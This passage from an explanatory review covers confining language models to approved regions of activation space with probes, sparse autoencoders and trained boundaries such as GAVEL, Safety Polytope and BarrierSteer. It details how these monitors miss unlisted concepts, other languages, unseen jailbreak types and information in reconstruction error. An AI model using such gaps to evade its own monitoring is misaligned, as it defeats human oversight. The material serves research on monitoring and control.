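# Using interpretability features to define what a language model is permitted to think about

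## What a permitted region of activation space is

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms them in a fixed series of steps, and uses the final lists to predict the next piece of text. A permitted region is a set of intermediate lists, or internal states, that the model's operator has approved in advance. While the model's internal state is inside the set, the model runs as usual. When the state falls outside, a second program refuses the request, alters the state or stops the run. Most tools that inspect a model's internals instead look for a few known warning signs and allow everything else.

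### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. The model keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and each layer takes that vector as input and adds to it. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than the token's identity. After the last layer, multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. A layer's activation space is the space of all vectors the layer could produce, and it typically has thousands of dimensions.

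Nobody can inspect such a space point by point. Dividing each axis of a 512-dimensional space into only ten intervals gives 10^512 cells. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic studied a small model with a layer of that size. They saw no way to search or enumerate the space unless it breaks up into parts that people can understand one at a time.

The usual candidate for such a part is a feature, a property that the model represents, such as the text being in Arabic or mentioning a particular bridge. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) works from the hypothesis that each feature has its own direction in activation space. If feature 1 is present with strength x₁ and feature 2 with strength x₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. In a well-known example from word vectors, the vector for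 "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

If all feature directions were at right angles to each other, a layer with d dimensions could hold at most d features, and no feature would affect the reading of another. Trained networks appear to hold many more than d, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in networks small enough to draw. One of them had to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present in the data, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely present, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. A small negative offset,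 followed by a function that sets negative numbers to zero, removes most of these faint readings. Because the features seldom occur together, the remaining errors add little to the network's total error. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives the general rule for this kind of toy network: the directions can all be orthogonal if the network represents no more features than it has dimensions, and otherwise some must overlap.

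Overlap between features makes it hard to draw a boundary. Suppose an auditor measures how closely an activation's direction matches that of known examples of deception. Unrelated features can score high on that measure only because their directions partly overlap with the deception feature's.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers mostly read activations with two tools. One is the probe, a small classifier that takes an activation and classifies it on one property, usually after training on labelled examples. *GAVEL* (2026) notes that a probe may be linear or non-linear. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and detects the property if the sum is above some threshold, which divides activation space in two with a flat plane. A related method needs no classifier. It takes the difference between activations with the property and activations without it,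 and uses that difference as the property's direction.

A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information, but not that the model has a feature for it there. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes an image model with a dog-head detector in one layer and only snout, fur and eye detectors in the layer before. The earlier detectors together predict a dog head very well, so a linear probe on their layer will seem to find a dog-head detector, though that layer is better understood as not having one yet.

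The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of non-negative strengths f₁, f₂, …, one for each latent in a learned dictionary. Its decoder then approximates x as the sum b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is the direction of one latent and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared distance between x and this approximation, plus a sparsity penalty equal to a constant λ times the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of the strengths to zero.

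To see what the penalty does, suppose activation space has two dimensions and the dictionary has four latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The first three are labelled "cooking", "French" and "poisons", and nobody has examined the fourth. The encoder multiplies the activation by each direction, subtracts 0.2 and sets negative results to zero. For the activation (3, 1), this gives strengths of 2.8, 0.8, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (2.8, 0.8). The missing (0.2, 0.2) is the reconstruction error. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.08 for the squared error plus 0.36 for the strengths. Strengths of 3.8, 1.8, 1 and 1 would produce the same vector, since opposite directions cancel, but would raise the penalty to 0.76. The penalty therefore favours describing the text as French and about cooking over a description that uses all four latents.

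In the same toy example, cooking and poisons point in opposite directions, so they partly cancel when both are present. Text with cooking at strength 3 and poisons at strength 2 would produce a first coordinate of 1, and the SAE would detect faint cooking and no poisons. Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks tend to put two features in opposite directions when the features never occur together in the data. The activation then represents the features worst in the unusual case where they do occur together.

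Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on their 512-neuron layer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals. The remaining variance, up to about a third, was reconstruction error, which no latent describes.

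### What "thinking about" something means here

We can define "the model is thinking about poison" in terms of measurements. The component of the activation that represents poison must exceed some strength, and changing it must change what the model does next. The second condition guards against measurements that only reflect a decision the model makes elsewhere.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, meets both halves. Its method, the Jacobian lens, assigns each vocabulary token a direction. Pushing the activation along that direction makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand prompts, to produce the token now or later. Researchers gave Claude a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction was active partway through the layers.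 When they swapped it for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. The paper takes no position on subjective experience, and defining a permitted region doesn't require taking one.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also shows that "thinking about" a concept has a narrower sense, which covers only deliberate use, and a wider one that includes automatic use. The lens directions account for less than a tenth of the variance in an activation. In one test, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" within this small part while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then said the language was French when asked to name it, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. It was still using the fact that the text was Spanish, by a route that the swap did not affect. A region that bounds only the reportable part of an activation would therefore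 restrict deliberate use of a concept, such as in multi-step reasoning, but could leave practised, automatic use unrestricted.

Prompts are a poor substitute for a boundary in activation space. In experiments, telling Claude to ignore a concept made the concept show up less often than asking for it did, but more often than never mentioning it.

A dangerous concept can also be active when nothing has gone wrong. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medicine without realising the risk, and "WARNING" and "dangerous" become active while Claude is still reading. A permitted region that excluded the concept of danger altogether would block the state that leads to a good reply. *DANGERLENS* (2026) examines the same situation in refusals, profiling which hazardous concepts remain accessible inside a model, and at which layers, while the model gives a safe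 answer. Templeton and colleagues, who found latents related to deception and bioweapons, distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. Anyone writing a specification has to decide which of these to forbid.

### The definition

Let h be the activation at a chosen layer for one token, a vector of d real numbers. A permitted region is a subset R of the d-dimensional space, together with a test of whether h lies in R and an action to take if it doesn't. The test usually computes a single score from h and compares it with a threshold. If h passes, the model continues with h unchanged. Otherwise, the system may return a refusal, end the run, or replace h with a corrected vector, such as the nearest point of R.

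The designers must also choose the layers and tokens at which the test runs, and the chance of wrongly blocking an answer grows with the number of tests. If a harmless token fails the test once in 10,000 times, and the failures are independent, about one in ten harmless 1,000-token answers will be blocked.

R is a set of vectors, defined without reference to concepts. How well it corresponds to a set of permitted thoughts depends on how well the directions, probes or latents used to define it capture what the model represents.

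### Ban lists and permit lists

A specification can name what is forbidden and allow the rest (a ban list) or name what is allowed and forbid the rest (a permit list). The two are geometrically interchangeable, since the complement of any forbidden set is an allowed one. But a ban list allows concepts that nobody considered, while a permit list forbids them.

In the toy dictionary, the activation (2, −3) has strengths of 1.8 for "cooking", zero for "French" and "poisons", and 2.8 for a fourth latent that nobody has examined. A ban list containing "poisons" allows this activation because the "poisons" latent is inactive. A permit list containing only "cooking" and "French" blocks it because the fourth latent is active and not on the list. If the fourth latent turns out to track sabotage, the permit list has blocked a harm that nobody anticipated. If it tracks sailing, the block was a mistake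 that will annoy the user. Not knowing what a latent tracks therefore leads to missed harms under a ban list and to refusals under a permit list, though people at least notice the refusals.

Researchers were concerned about unforeseen safety problems before the tools existed. Olah's *Interpretability*, a topic prompt for a 2021 call for research proposals, divided possible safety failures into known and unknown ones and asked for work that would let auditors catch problems they had not anticipated.

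*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) supports the permit side with evidence from prompts. Its system learns what acceptable prompts look like in a space that represents meaning, without training on harmful examples, and flags prompts that deviate strongly. Across 18 benchmarks it matched or beat the best earlier methods, with up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models. A version trained only on safe English text transferred to more than 14 languages. At least for prompts, then, forbidding the unfamiliar need not produce a large number of false alarms. A boundary that works on the meaning of prompts may not work on the internal state of a running model.

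The drawbacks of a permit list also depend on the model's job. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) lists "application-domain boundaries" as one of the things researchers mean by safety. In this sense, an input outside a system's intended domain counts as unsafe even if it is harmless. For a model that only answers questions about train tickets, blocking a poem is correct behaviour. A general assistant has no such boundary, so its permit list would have to cover nearly everything people talk about.

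### Three ways to state the region

The simplest way to define a permitted region is to set bounds along chosen directions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a single direction v, which separates a model's default assistant character from other characters it can play. The permitted region is every activation whose component along v is at least τ. If an activation falls below τ, the method adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ and leaves its other components unchanged. For example, with v = (1, 0) and τ = 1.5, (1, 2) becomes (1.5, 2). The paper sets τ at the 25th percentile of the component along v across a large set of sample responses, some in the assistant character and some in others. This value is close to the average for ordinary assistant responses.

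Several bounds applied together define a polytope, a region with flat faces. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) writes it as the set of feature vectors f with φᵀf ≤ ξ, where each column of φ gives the orientation of one face and the matching entry of ξ gives its position. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) describes how the faces come to specialise in different kinds of harm. It also draws such boundaries in the space of SAE latents, where the learned boundary ended up with just two planes.

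A polytope with few faces behaves like a ban list, even though it looks like a permit list because it encloses what is safe. Its faces are placed where someone had unsafe examples to exclude. A bounded region in d dimensions needs at least d + 1 faces, so with thousands of dimensions and a few dozen faces, the region is unbounded in most directions. A concept that moves the activation along one of those directions never crosses a face.

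Bounds also depend on the conditions under which they were measured. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set on English text do not transfer to other languages.

A set of allowed latents is closer to a full permit list. The region then contains the activations on which every latent outside the set stays below some small threshold. It also needs a limit on reconstruction error, because otherwise anything the dictionary fails to describe would be permitted. The threshold must be chosen carefully, since a latent can respond to a wider range of things when it is weakly active. Templeton and colleagues found a latent whose strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weak ones also included other bridges and tourist attractions.

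If at most k latents may be active together, each choice of k directions spans a cone, and the describable activations form a union of many cones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines its reportable subspace this way, usually with k no higher than 25, but uses it to describe what the model is doing rather than restrict it.

The last option is to learn a region of ordinary activity from examples. This means recording activations during approved use and permitting new ones that lie close enough to them. Nobody has to name a concept, which removes the problem of bad labels, but a failed test gives only the activation's distance from the recorded ones, without explaining why it differed. The region also depends heavily on what the approved use included.

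On the two toy activations these specifications disagree:

| Specification | Condition | (3, 1) | (2, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban list | "poisons" is inactive | passes | passes |
| One bound | first coordinate is at least 1.5 | passes | passes |
| Allowed latents | only "cooking" and "French" are active | passes | fails |
| Learned region | within 2 of the approved average, (2.5, 1.5) | passes | fails |

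### The ambition to list every feature

The idea that features could support a guarantee, and not just an alarm, goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The paper notes that we would like to be confident that a model will *never* deliberately deceive or manipulate, but that it was then unclear how anyone could show this. It proposes listing all the features in the model. With that list, one could make claims about every feature, and so cover the model's behaviour as a whole, including behaviour that nobody had thought to test.

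Olah returned to the plan in 2023 and explained why it is unusual for machine learning, which normally measures average performance over a known distribution of data. A claim that a model will never do something must hold even in the worst case, on inputs unlike any in training. Olah called the plan vague and highly speculative, and said it depended on first solving superposition and then making the solution work for very large models.

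A definition based on features has to meet three difficult requirements. First, the list of features has to be complete, but nobody knows in advance how many features a model has, and critics doubt that any list could be complete. Second, each label has to describe its feature accurately. This can fail when, for example, a general latent doesn't activate because a more specific one has absorbed its direction. Third, the definition has to hold outside the training data. Elhage and colleagues noticed that features that occur together are often orthogonal, so a narrow slice of the data can appear free of superposition. They warned that the absence of superposition in such a slice would not be enough to support safety claims.

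Even a complete and correct list of features would not show how the model uses them. Elhage and colleagues expect any model that represents the world to represent unsavoury behaviour too, so a model with no deception features is the wrong goal. They suggest claiming instead that the deception features take no part in certain circuits, which are connected groups of features that carry out particular computations. Supporting that claim requires knowing how the features connect, as well as having the list.

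They saw two basic routes to the list, and hybrids of them: build models without superposition, or take an ordinary model and work out its directions afterwards. Bricken and colleagues tried the first and abandoned it. Forcing very sparse activity did remove superposition, but single neurons still responded to unrelated things. A model with one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by its own token, shows why. If the neuron responds to one situation only, the model predicts that case perfectly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it responds to two situations, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Because training reduces loss, it tends to produce the neuron that responds to two situations. That left the second route, which is why the SAE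 became the standard tool.

A permit list requires naming only the features that the job needs, rather than every feature in the model. The rest can stay unnamed as long as the membership test detects when something outside the list is active. With a dictionary like the ones for Claude 3 Sonnet, an unlisted concept might appear as a latent outside the allowed set, where the test can catch it. It might instead lie in the third of the variance that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. In that case, the limit on reconstruction error has to be loose enough to allow ordinary text and tight enough to exclude the concept.

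## Choosing the terms of the specification: probes, behaviour detectors or learned dictionaries

An operator writing a permit list needs terms for the permitted activities, and each term must correspond to something measurable in the model's activations. For example, "answering questions about train tickets" can be a term only if a program can compute a number from the activations that is high during that activity and low otherwise. Such numbers can come from a probe for one property, a set of detectors for named behaviours, or the latents of an SAE.

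| Source of terms | Labels it needs | What it can name | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single probe | Examples with and without one property | That property, as the examples happen to define it | Everything else |
| Behaviour detectors | Example texts for every behaviour in the vocabulary | Those behaviours and combinations of them | Behaviour outside the vocabulary |
| SAE dictionary | None for training, but an explanation for each latent in use | Whatever the latents turn out to track | Features without a latent, and anything in the reconstruction error |

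With a single probe, the training examples are in effect the specification. A probe trained on a general hate-speech dataset learns whatever separates that dataset from ordinary text. In *GAVEL*'s example, such a detector flags harmless discussion of ethnic cultures. Changing the policy also means collecting another dataset and retraining the probe. GAVEL builds its rules from smaller, reusable terms to try to avoid both problems.

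### How GAVEL turns example texts into rules

GAVEL's terms are "cognitive elements", small units of model behaviour, and its published vocabulary has 23 of them. Seven are instructions to the user, such as to click a link or send something. Three are tasks, such as creating content or building trust. Six are ways of behaving, including making threats and posing as a human, and seven are topics, including taxation and payment tools.

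The researchers started each element with a few hundred short texts written by GPT-4.1. One for "threaten" is "You will regret this unless you pay me." Simply running these texts through the monitored model produced activations that matched the intended element poorly, so the researchers asked the model to think about the element while revising the text, and recorded activations on the tokens it wrote in response.

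Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. GAVEL records the attention outputs from a block of middle and late layers and joins them into one vector per token. A small recurrent network takes these vectors five tokens at a time and gives each element its own probability. The probabilities don't have to add up to one, so "build trust" and "taxation" can both be high on the same token. Although each training example illustrates only one element, 54% of the malicious dialogues GAVEL detected had tokens with several elements active.

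The rules apply to a window of recent tokens, which in the experiments usually covered the whole conversation. An element counts as present if its probability passes a threshold on any token in the window. The phishing rule, for instance, fires when "create content" is present together with at least one of "click", "provide" and "personal information". The system can then stop the model, substitute a prepared reply or steer the activations. The experiments tested only whether the rules fire when they should.

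They covered nine kinds of misuse, each with a set of 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. On the model Mistral-7B, detectors trained on attention outputs caught 95.5% of the misuse on average, against 82.3% for detectors trained on MLP outputs. More than half of that gap comes from racism, where the attention detectors caught 100% and the MLP detectors 31%. Without racism, the averages are 95% and about 89%, and the MLP detectors did slightly better on SQL injection (a way of attacking databases).

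The false-alarm figures are less settled. In the comparison of attention and MLP outputs, the attention version wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless conversations for racism and 14% for e-commerce scams, but GAVEL's main results give 0% for both. The rate was 8.8% on everyday conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, and 0.8% on a second dataset. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the misuse conversations, which may make detection easier than it would be with real users.

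There is still decent evidence that small terms help. A classifier trained directly on the nine misuse categories wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged none in its main results. GAVEL's detectors, trained only on English texts, also caught between 86% and 98% of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin across the four categories tested. They picked up some things that are hard to see in the text, too. When a model wove self-promotion into medical advice, GAVEL detected 73% of cases, while GPT-4 detected 24% by reading the conversation. The monitoring added less than 1% to the running time.

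### Rewriting the phishing rule as a permit rule

Write C for creating content, K for telling the user to click, P for telling the user to provide something, and I for personal information. The ban rule is:

stop if C and (K or P or I)

Like any ban list, it can be restated as what may continue:

continue if not C, or if none of K, P and I is present

A conversation about making nerve agents still passes, so a real permit rule has to start from the job. Suppose a rail company uses the model to draft emails to customers, and let T stand for train travel. A first attempt might be:

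continue only if C and T, and nothing else is going on

The vocabulary has no T, so someone has to write examples for it, as well as for greetings, apologies, refunds, fares, grammar corrections and anything else that belongs in a customer email. Some of these emails will also ask the customer to click a link or give a booking number, which the phishing rule bans. Distinguishing these emails from phishing would require a finer term, such as whether the link leads to the company's own site, and the model's activations may not contain that information.

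Ban rules and permit rules need different tests across the window. A ban rule can record an element as present after a single appearance, because one threat anywhere in a conversation is enough to break the rule. If a permit rule did the same, one sentence about trains would make everything around it permitted. A permit rule has to check that every token shows a permitted element, so the detectors also have to handle tokens such as commas and "the", which don't indicate a topic on their own.

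The hardest part of a permit rule is establishing that nothing else is going on. If all 23 probabilities are low, the conversation may be about baking bread or about some harm that none of the example texts covered. GAVEL trains without harmless data, which saves work when building a ban list but leaves the detectors unable to learn to distinguish ordinary activations from unfamiliar ones. A permit rule would need a separate test for unfamiliar activations, such as checking whether they fall outside a region learned from approved use.

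Under a permit rule, missed detections also cause refusals. If the system must detect three permitted elements before it allows an ordinary reply, and each detector independently recognises its element 95% of the time, all three are detected in about 86% of replies. The system therefore blocks about one good reply in seven.

### SAE latents as classifiers

An SAE could solve the vocabulary problem, because training produces thousands of terms without anyone having to think of them. This works only if individual latents, or small groups of them, detect concepts reliably enough to go into a rule.

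Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they took the layer 20 activation of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, on the last token of the prompt and encoded it with an SAE. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a simple classifier to them. They compared this classifier with five standard methods applied to the original activation.

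Because a method can come out best on some tasks by chance, the researchers simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result. The practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes. The researchers had expected SAEs to help when data was scarce, unbalanced or badly labelled, but found no average gain in any of these conditions.

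In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a small advantage for SAE latents on one dataset when they combined information from all the tokens in a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced a similar result. When they took each latent's highest value across the prompt, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way of combining tokens.

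One of their latents detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) On French versions of the same prompts the AUC was 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. A specification that banned this latent would therefore miss the phrase in French, and one that permitted it could block the French phrase, which presumably activates some other latent that the permit list omits.

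In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results for detecting harmful intent in prompts, a task closer to a safety specification. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests, some of them disguised with jailbreaks (text designed to get round a model's safety training), then tested them on different datasets and on jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. A linear probe scored an AUC of 0.999. The best single latent could not fit even the training data. Groups of about 20 latents could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

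They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. AUC fell by only about 0.002 on familiar data, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The reconstruction error therefore contained some of the information that identifies harmful intent, and rules about latents cannot use that information.

It isn't clear why the latents did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts that the model uses, or the dictionary may lack some of the concepts that matter. The comparison was also a little unfair to SAEs. The team had noticed by inspecting latents that only the harmless examples contained questions, and they corrected this before training the linear probe. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to look for question marks.

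More recent results are better for SAEs. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) needs only a safe or unsafe label for each conversation, not for each token. It scores latents by how much more strongly they activate on unsafe conversations than on safe ones, relative to their variability, and keeps the top 32. At every token it adds up the activations of these latents, weighted by their scores, and interrupts the model if the total passes a threshold.

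They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The latents averaged 84.3 on model responses, against 77.0 for the best rival that also monitors text as it appears. All of that advantage came from one of the three datasets, where the latents scored 88.8 against 63.7. They did worse than the rival on another dataset and about the same on the third. On user prompts, the latents led by 90.8 to 84.4. The rivals were dedicated safety systems, and none was a linear probe trained on the same activations and labels. SAEs lost to such probes in the earlier work.

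Boolean rules over latents, the closest SAE equivalent of GAVEL, have so far done poorly. In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on harmful prompts. Only 134 latents were both reasonably active and responsive to meaningful words, and all of them responded to several categories of harm. The best rule required eight latents to pass their thresholds on the same token. It caught 78.8% of harmful prompts but also blocked 21.6% of harmless ones. A rule that fired on any single latent blocked 91.2% of harmless prompts. This was a weak test of the idea, since the model had only a billion parameters and the SAE read its first layer. Fang and colleagues found that moving from an early layer to a middle one raised F1 by roughly 20 points.

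### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the disappointing results all come from tasks where an SAE has to detect a concept chosen in advance or make the model express it. SAEs are at a disadvantage on these tasks because an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation. In the successful applications, researchers use SAEs to discover concepts, such as those in a headline that predict whether people will click on it, or those a model represents while it adds two numbers. Peng and colleagues accept that results on known concepts are improving too.

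Writing a specification involves both kinds of work. Enforcing a rule means acting on known concepts, for which the evidence mostly favours probes and trained detectors. Drafting the rule involves discovery. The rail company could run a few thousand approved emails through an SAE, see which latents are often active, and find activities that its designers forgot to list. It could then train an ordinary detector for each. Even for discovery, the SAE's advantage may be mostly convenience. In one of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished human text from ChatGPT's by its punctuation, which exposed a flaw in the data. An ordinary classifier pointed to the same flaw when they ran it over a large collection of text.

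Discovery can also work with a very incomplete dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known features and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Even 9% of the features can be a useful source of hypotheses, but a permit list would miss much unlisted activity if real dictionaries are similarly incomplete.

Even for well-known harms, finding the right latents takes a lot of work. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) searched Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, for latents about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. The search used 10,000 pairs of queries. In each pair, the second query was a language model's rewrite of the first that removed one concept and kept everything else. A latent became a candidate for a concept if more than 75% of its activations fell on the original queries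 and it activated on more than 20% of the originals for that concept.

A reasoning model then read samples of text on which the candidate latent was active to different degrees, and wrote an explanation of the latent. A model given only this explanation predicted where the latent would activate in other text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Predicting activations for segments of text rather than for each token cut the cost of this check by 55%.

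The resulting public database contains 1,758 latents, but many would make weak terms in a rule. A latent could qualify while missing almost four-fifths of the relevant queries, and feature absorption is one possible cause. Explanations in the largest set scored 0.29 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. Three latents that tracked pornographic websites barely activated on onlyfans.com, even though the model confidently identified it as an adult site. Most of this evidence is correlational, since the researchers changed only a few latents to test their effect on the model's behaviour.

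The number of safety latents depended heavily on how many latents the SAE could use at once:

| Latents active per token | Reconstruction error | Safety latents found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

Weng and colleagues suggest that safety concepts are rare in text, so a less sparse SAE devotes fewer latents to them. This is a problem for a permit list, which needs both low reconstruction error and latents that people can name. In these experiments, the SAE with the lowest error had no nameable safety latents. Even the best dictionary's 1,160 safety latents make up less than 6% of its 20,480. A ban list can use these latents alone, but a permit list needs explanations for the latents that ordinary, permitted text activates, most of which are in the other 94%.

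### What laboratories do with probes and features

Smith and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would put less effort into basic SAE research after its own experiments and similar findings elsewhere, but would keep using SAEs for tasks such as debugging datasets. They were much more positive about linear probes, and expected that developers could already use them for low-compute monitoring of unsafe behaviour in frontier models.

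Alibaba, whose researchers led Safe-SAIL, released the project's SAEs and explanations with an interactive tool. When a user enters a query, the tool shows which safety latents are most active on each token. The tool is for diagnosis, and the project's attempts to control the model through the latents were preliminary.

In both cases the main use is detection or explanation, and neither laboratory describes confining a model to an approved set of activations. Both accounts are about research, so they don't show whether probes in any company's live products do more than flag problems. NExT-Guard, from university researchers, goes further by interrupting the model, but it enforces a ban list, because all its latents are selected for their association with unsafe content.

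## Drawing the boundary from examples

After an operator chooses the features, someone has to decide which of their values to permit. Nobody can set sensible limits by hand for thousands of numbers, so researchers collect examples and use a training procedure to set the boundary. The examples can include both safe and unsafe text, or only text from approved use. That choice largely determines whether an activation unlike any of the examples is permitted.

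### Flat boundaries from labelled text

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* presents the Safety Polytope (SaP), a method that learns from both safe and unsafe text. The researchers ran each model on adversarial prompts, labelled the replies safe or unsafe, and recorded the layer 20 activation at every token. Each token took the label of its whole reply, so even "the" counts as unsafe in an unsafe reply.

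A "concept encoder" first turns the activation h into a list f of 16,384 non-negative numbers. It works like an SAE's encoder, but there is no decoder, and it learns from the safety labels. The permitted region contains every activation whose f satisfies K inequalities:

φ₁·f ≤ ξ₁, φ₂·f ≤ ξ₂, …, φ_K·f ≤ ξ_K

Each inequality keeps the half-space on one side of a flat face. Write sₖ = φₖ·f − ξₖ for the score on face k, so that a positive score means the activation is outside that face. Training adds up the following costs, where m is a safety margin:

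- each safe example costs max(0, m + s₁) + … + max(0, m + s_K)
- each unsafe example costs max(0, m − s_z), where z is the one face assigned to exclude it

A safe example must lie inside every face, but an unsafe one needs to lie outside only one. With two faces and m = 1, a safe example with scores of −3 and −0.5 has a loss of 0.5, because it is only half a unit inside the second face. An unsafe example with scores of −3 and 0.4, assigned to the second face, has a loss of 0.6. Two further penalties keep f sparse and the φ's small.

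Assigning each unsafe example to the face it violates most could leave a few faces with all the examples. SaP therefore moves examples at random between the faces they violate until the assignments are reasonably spread out. Even so, the researchers found that many faces rarely responded to anything in the training data.

To correct an activation outside the region, SaP looks for the nearest one inside, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes. Finding it exactly is slow, so SaP approximates it in 100 small steps that balance keeping the distance short against reducing violations of the region's boundary. Depending on the settings, these steps can also push the activation deeper into the region than necessary.

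The researchers trained on the three types of adversarial prompt that worked best against each model and tested on nine types. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Accuracy of polytope | Accuracy of plain network | Harmful replies, before and after correction | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 97.3% | 12.9%, 0.3% | 45.8%, 45.7% |
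| Ministral-8B | 90.8% | 92.9% | 55.8%, 3.3% | 63.4%, 63.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0% | 87.6% | 27.6%, 11.8% | 52.7%, 52.7% |

Almost all of Qwen2's remaining 11.8% of harmful replies came from one type of adversarial prompt, which was not in the training data and still succeeded every time. On the other eight types, no more than 1.5% of replies were harmful.

The plain network in the table is an ordinary classifier with about as many parameters as the polytope. It recognised unsafe activations better, but correcting activations with it worked much worse, leaving about 5% of replies harmful on Llama2 and 41% on Ministral. The researchers attribute the polytope's better corrections to its geometry. A classifier only has to put each example on the right side of its boundary, but a correction also depends on where the activation ends up after crossing, so high accuracy is only weak evidence that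 a classifier will correct activations well.

Correction can hide false blocks, so the unchanged MMLU scores don't show that the region has few of them. The researchers also tried a version that outputs "Sorry" whenever an activation falls outside the polytope. With that version, Ministral's MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The polytope must therefore have excluded activations on a large share of harmless exam questions. With correction, the model could presumably still pick the right answer after a small change to its activation. An operator who wants to refuse or stop instead of correcting would need a much better boundary for this model.

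Ministral's low rate of harmful replies may also be partly due to SaP degrading its output. The researchers noticed that SaP made this model's replies to many adversarial prompts incoherent, and an incoherent reply is unlikely to count as harmful.

Without the encoder, 51.5% of Ministral's replies to seven types of adversarial prompt were harmful, compared with 1.7% with it. The encoder made no clear difference for Qwen2. Using the encoder also made the faces easier to interpret. In one analysis, one face responded mainly to bullying and another to kidnapping, though the training examples were labeled only "safe" or "unsafe".

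Having many faces helped with both correction and classification, though most of the benefit came from the first 30 or so. On BeaverTails, a dataset of 330,000 sentences in 14 categories of harm, classification accuracy with Ministral's activations, averaged over the categories, rose from 76.8% with one face to 82.5% with 40. The gain was much smaller when one polytope had to cover all the categories. In that case, accuracy with Llama2's activations was 81.2% for a single face, 82.2% for the full polytope and 83.9% for a plain network.

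### Curved boundaries

Flat faces restrict the shape of the boundary, and taking 100 steps to correct a token is slow. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with BarrierSteer, a method that adapts control barrier functions, which robotics engineers use to keep a machine within safe limits.

A barrier b is a function that gives each activation a number, positive inside the permitted region and negative outside. BarrierSteer uses a small neural network for each barrier, so the boundary can curve, and trains four barriers by default. As in SaP, a safe activation must pass every barrier and an unsafe one must fail at least one.

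The method treats a reply as a path through activation space, with one point per token. Let u₀ be the change from the previous token's activation to the current one, h. If h fails a barrier, BarrierSteer looks for the change u that is closest to u₀ and satisfies

g·u + α·b(h) ≥ 0

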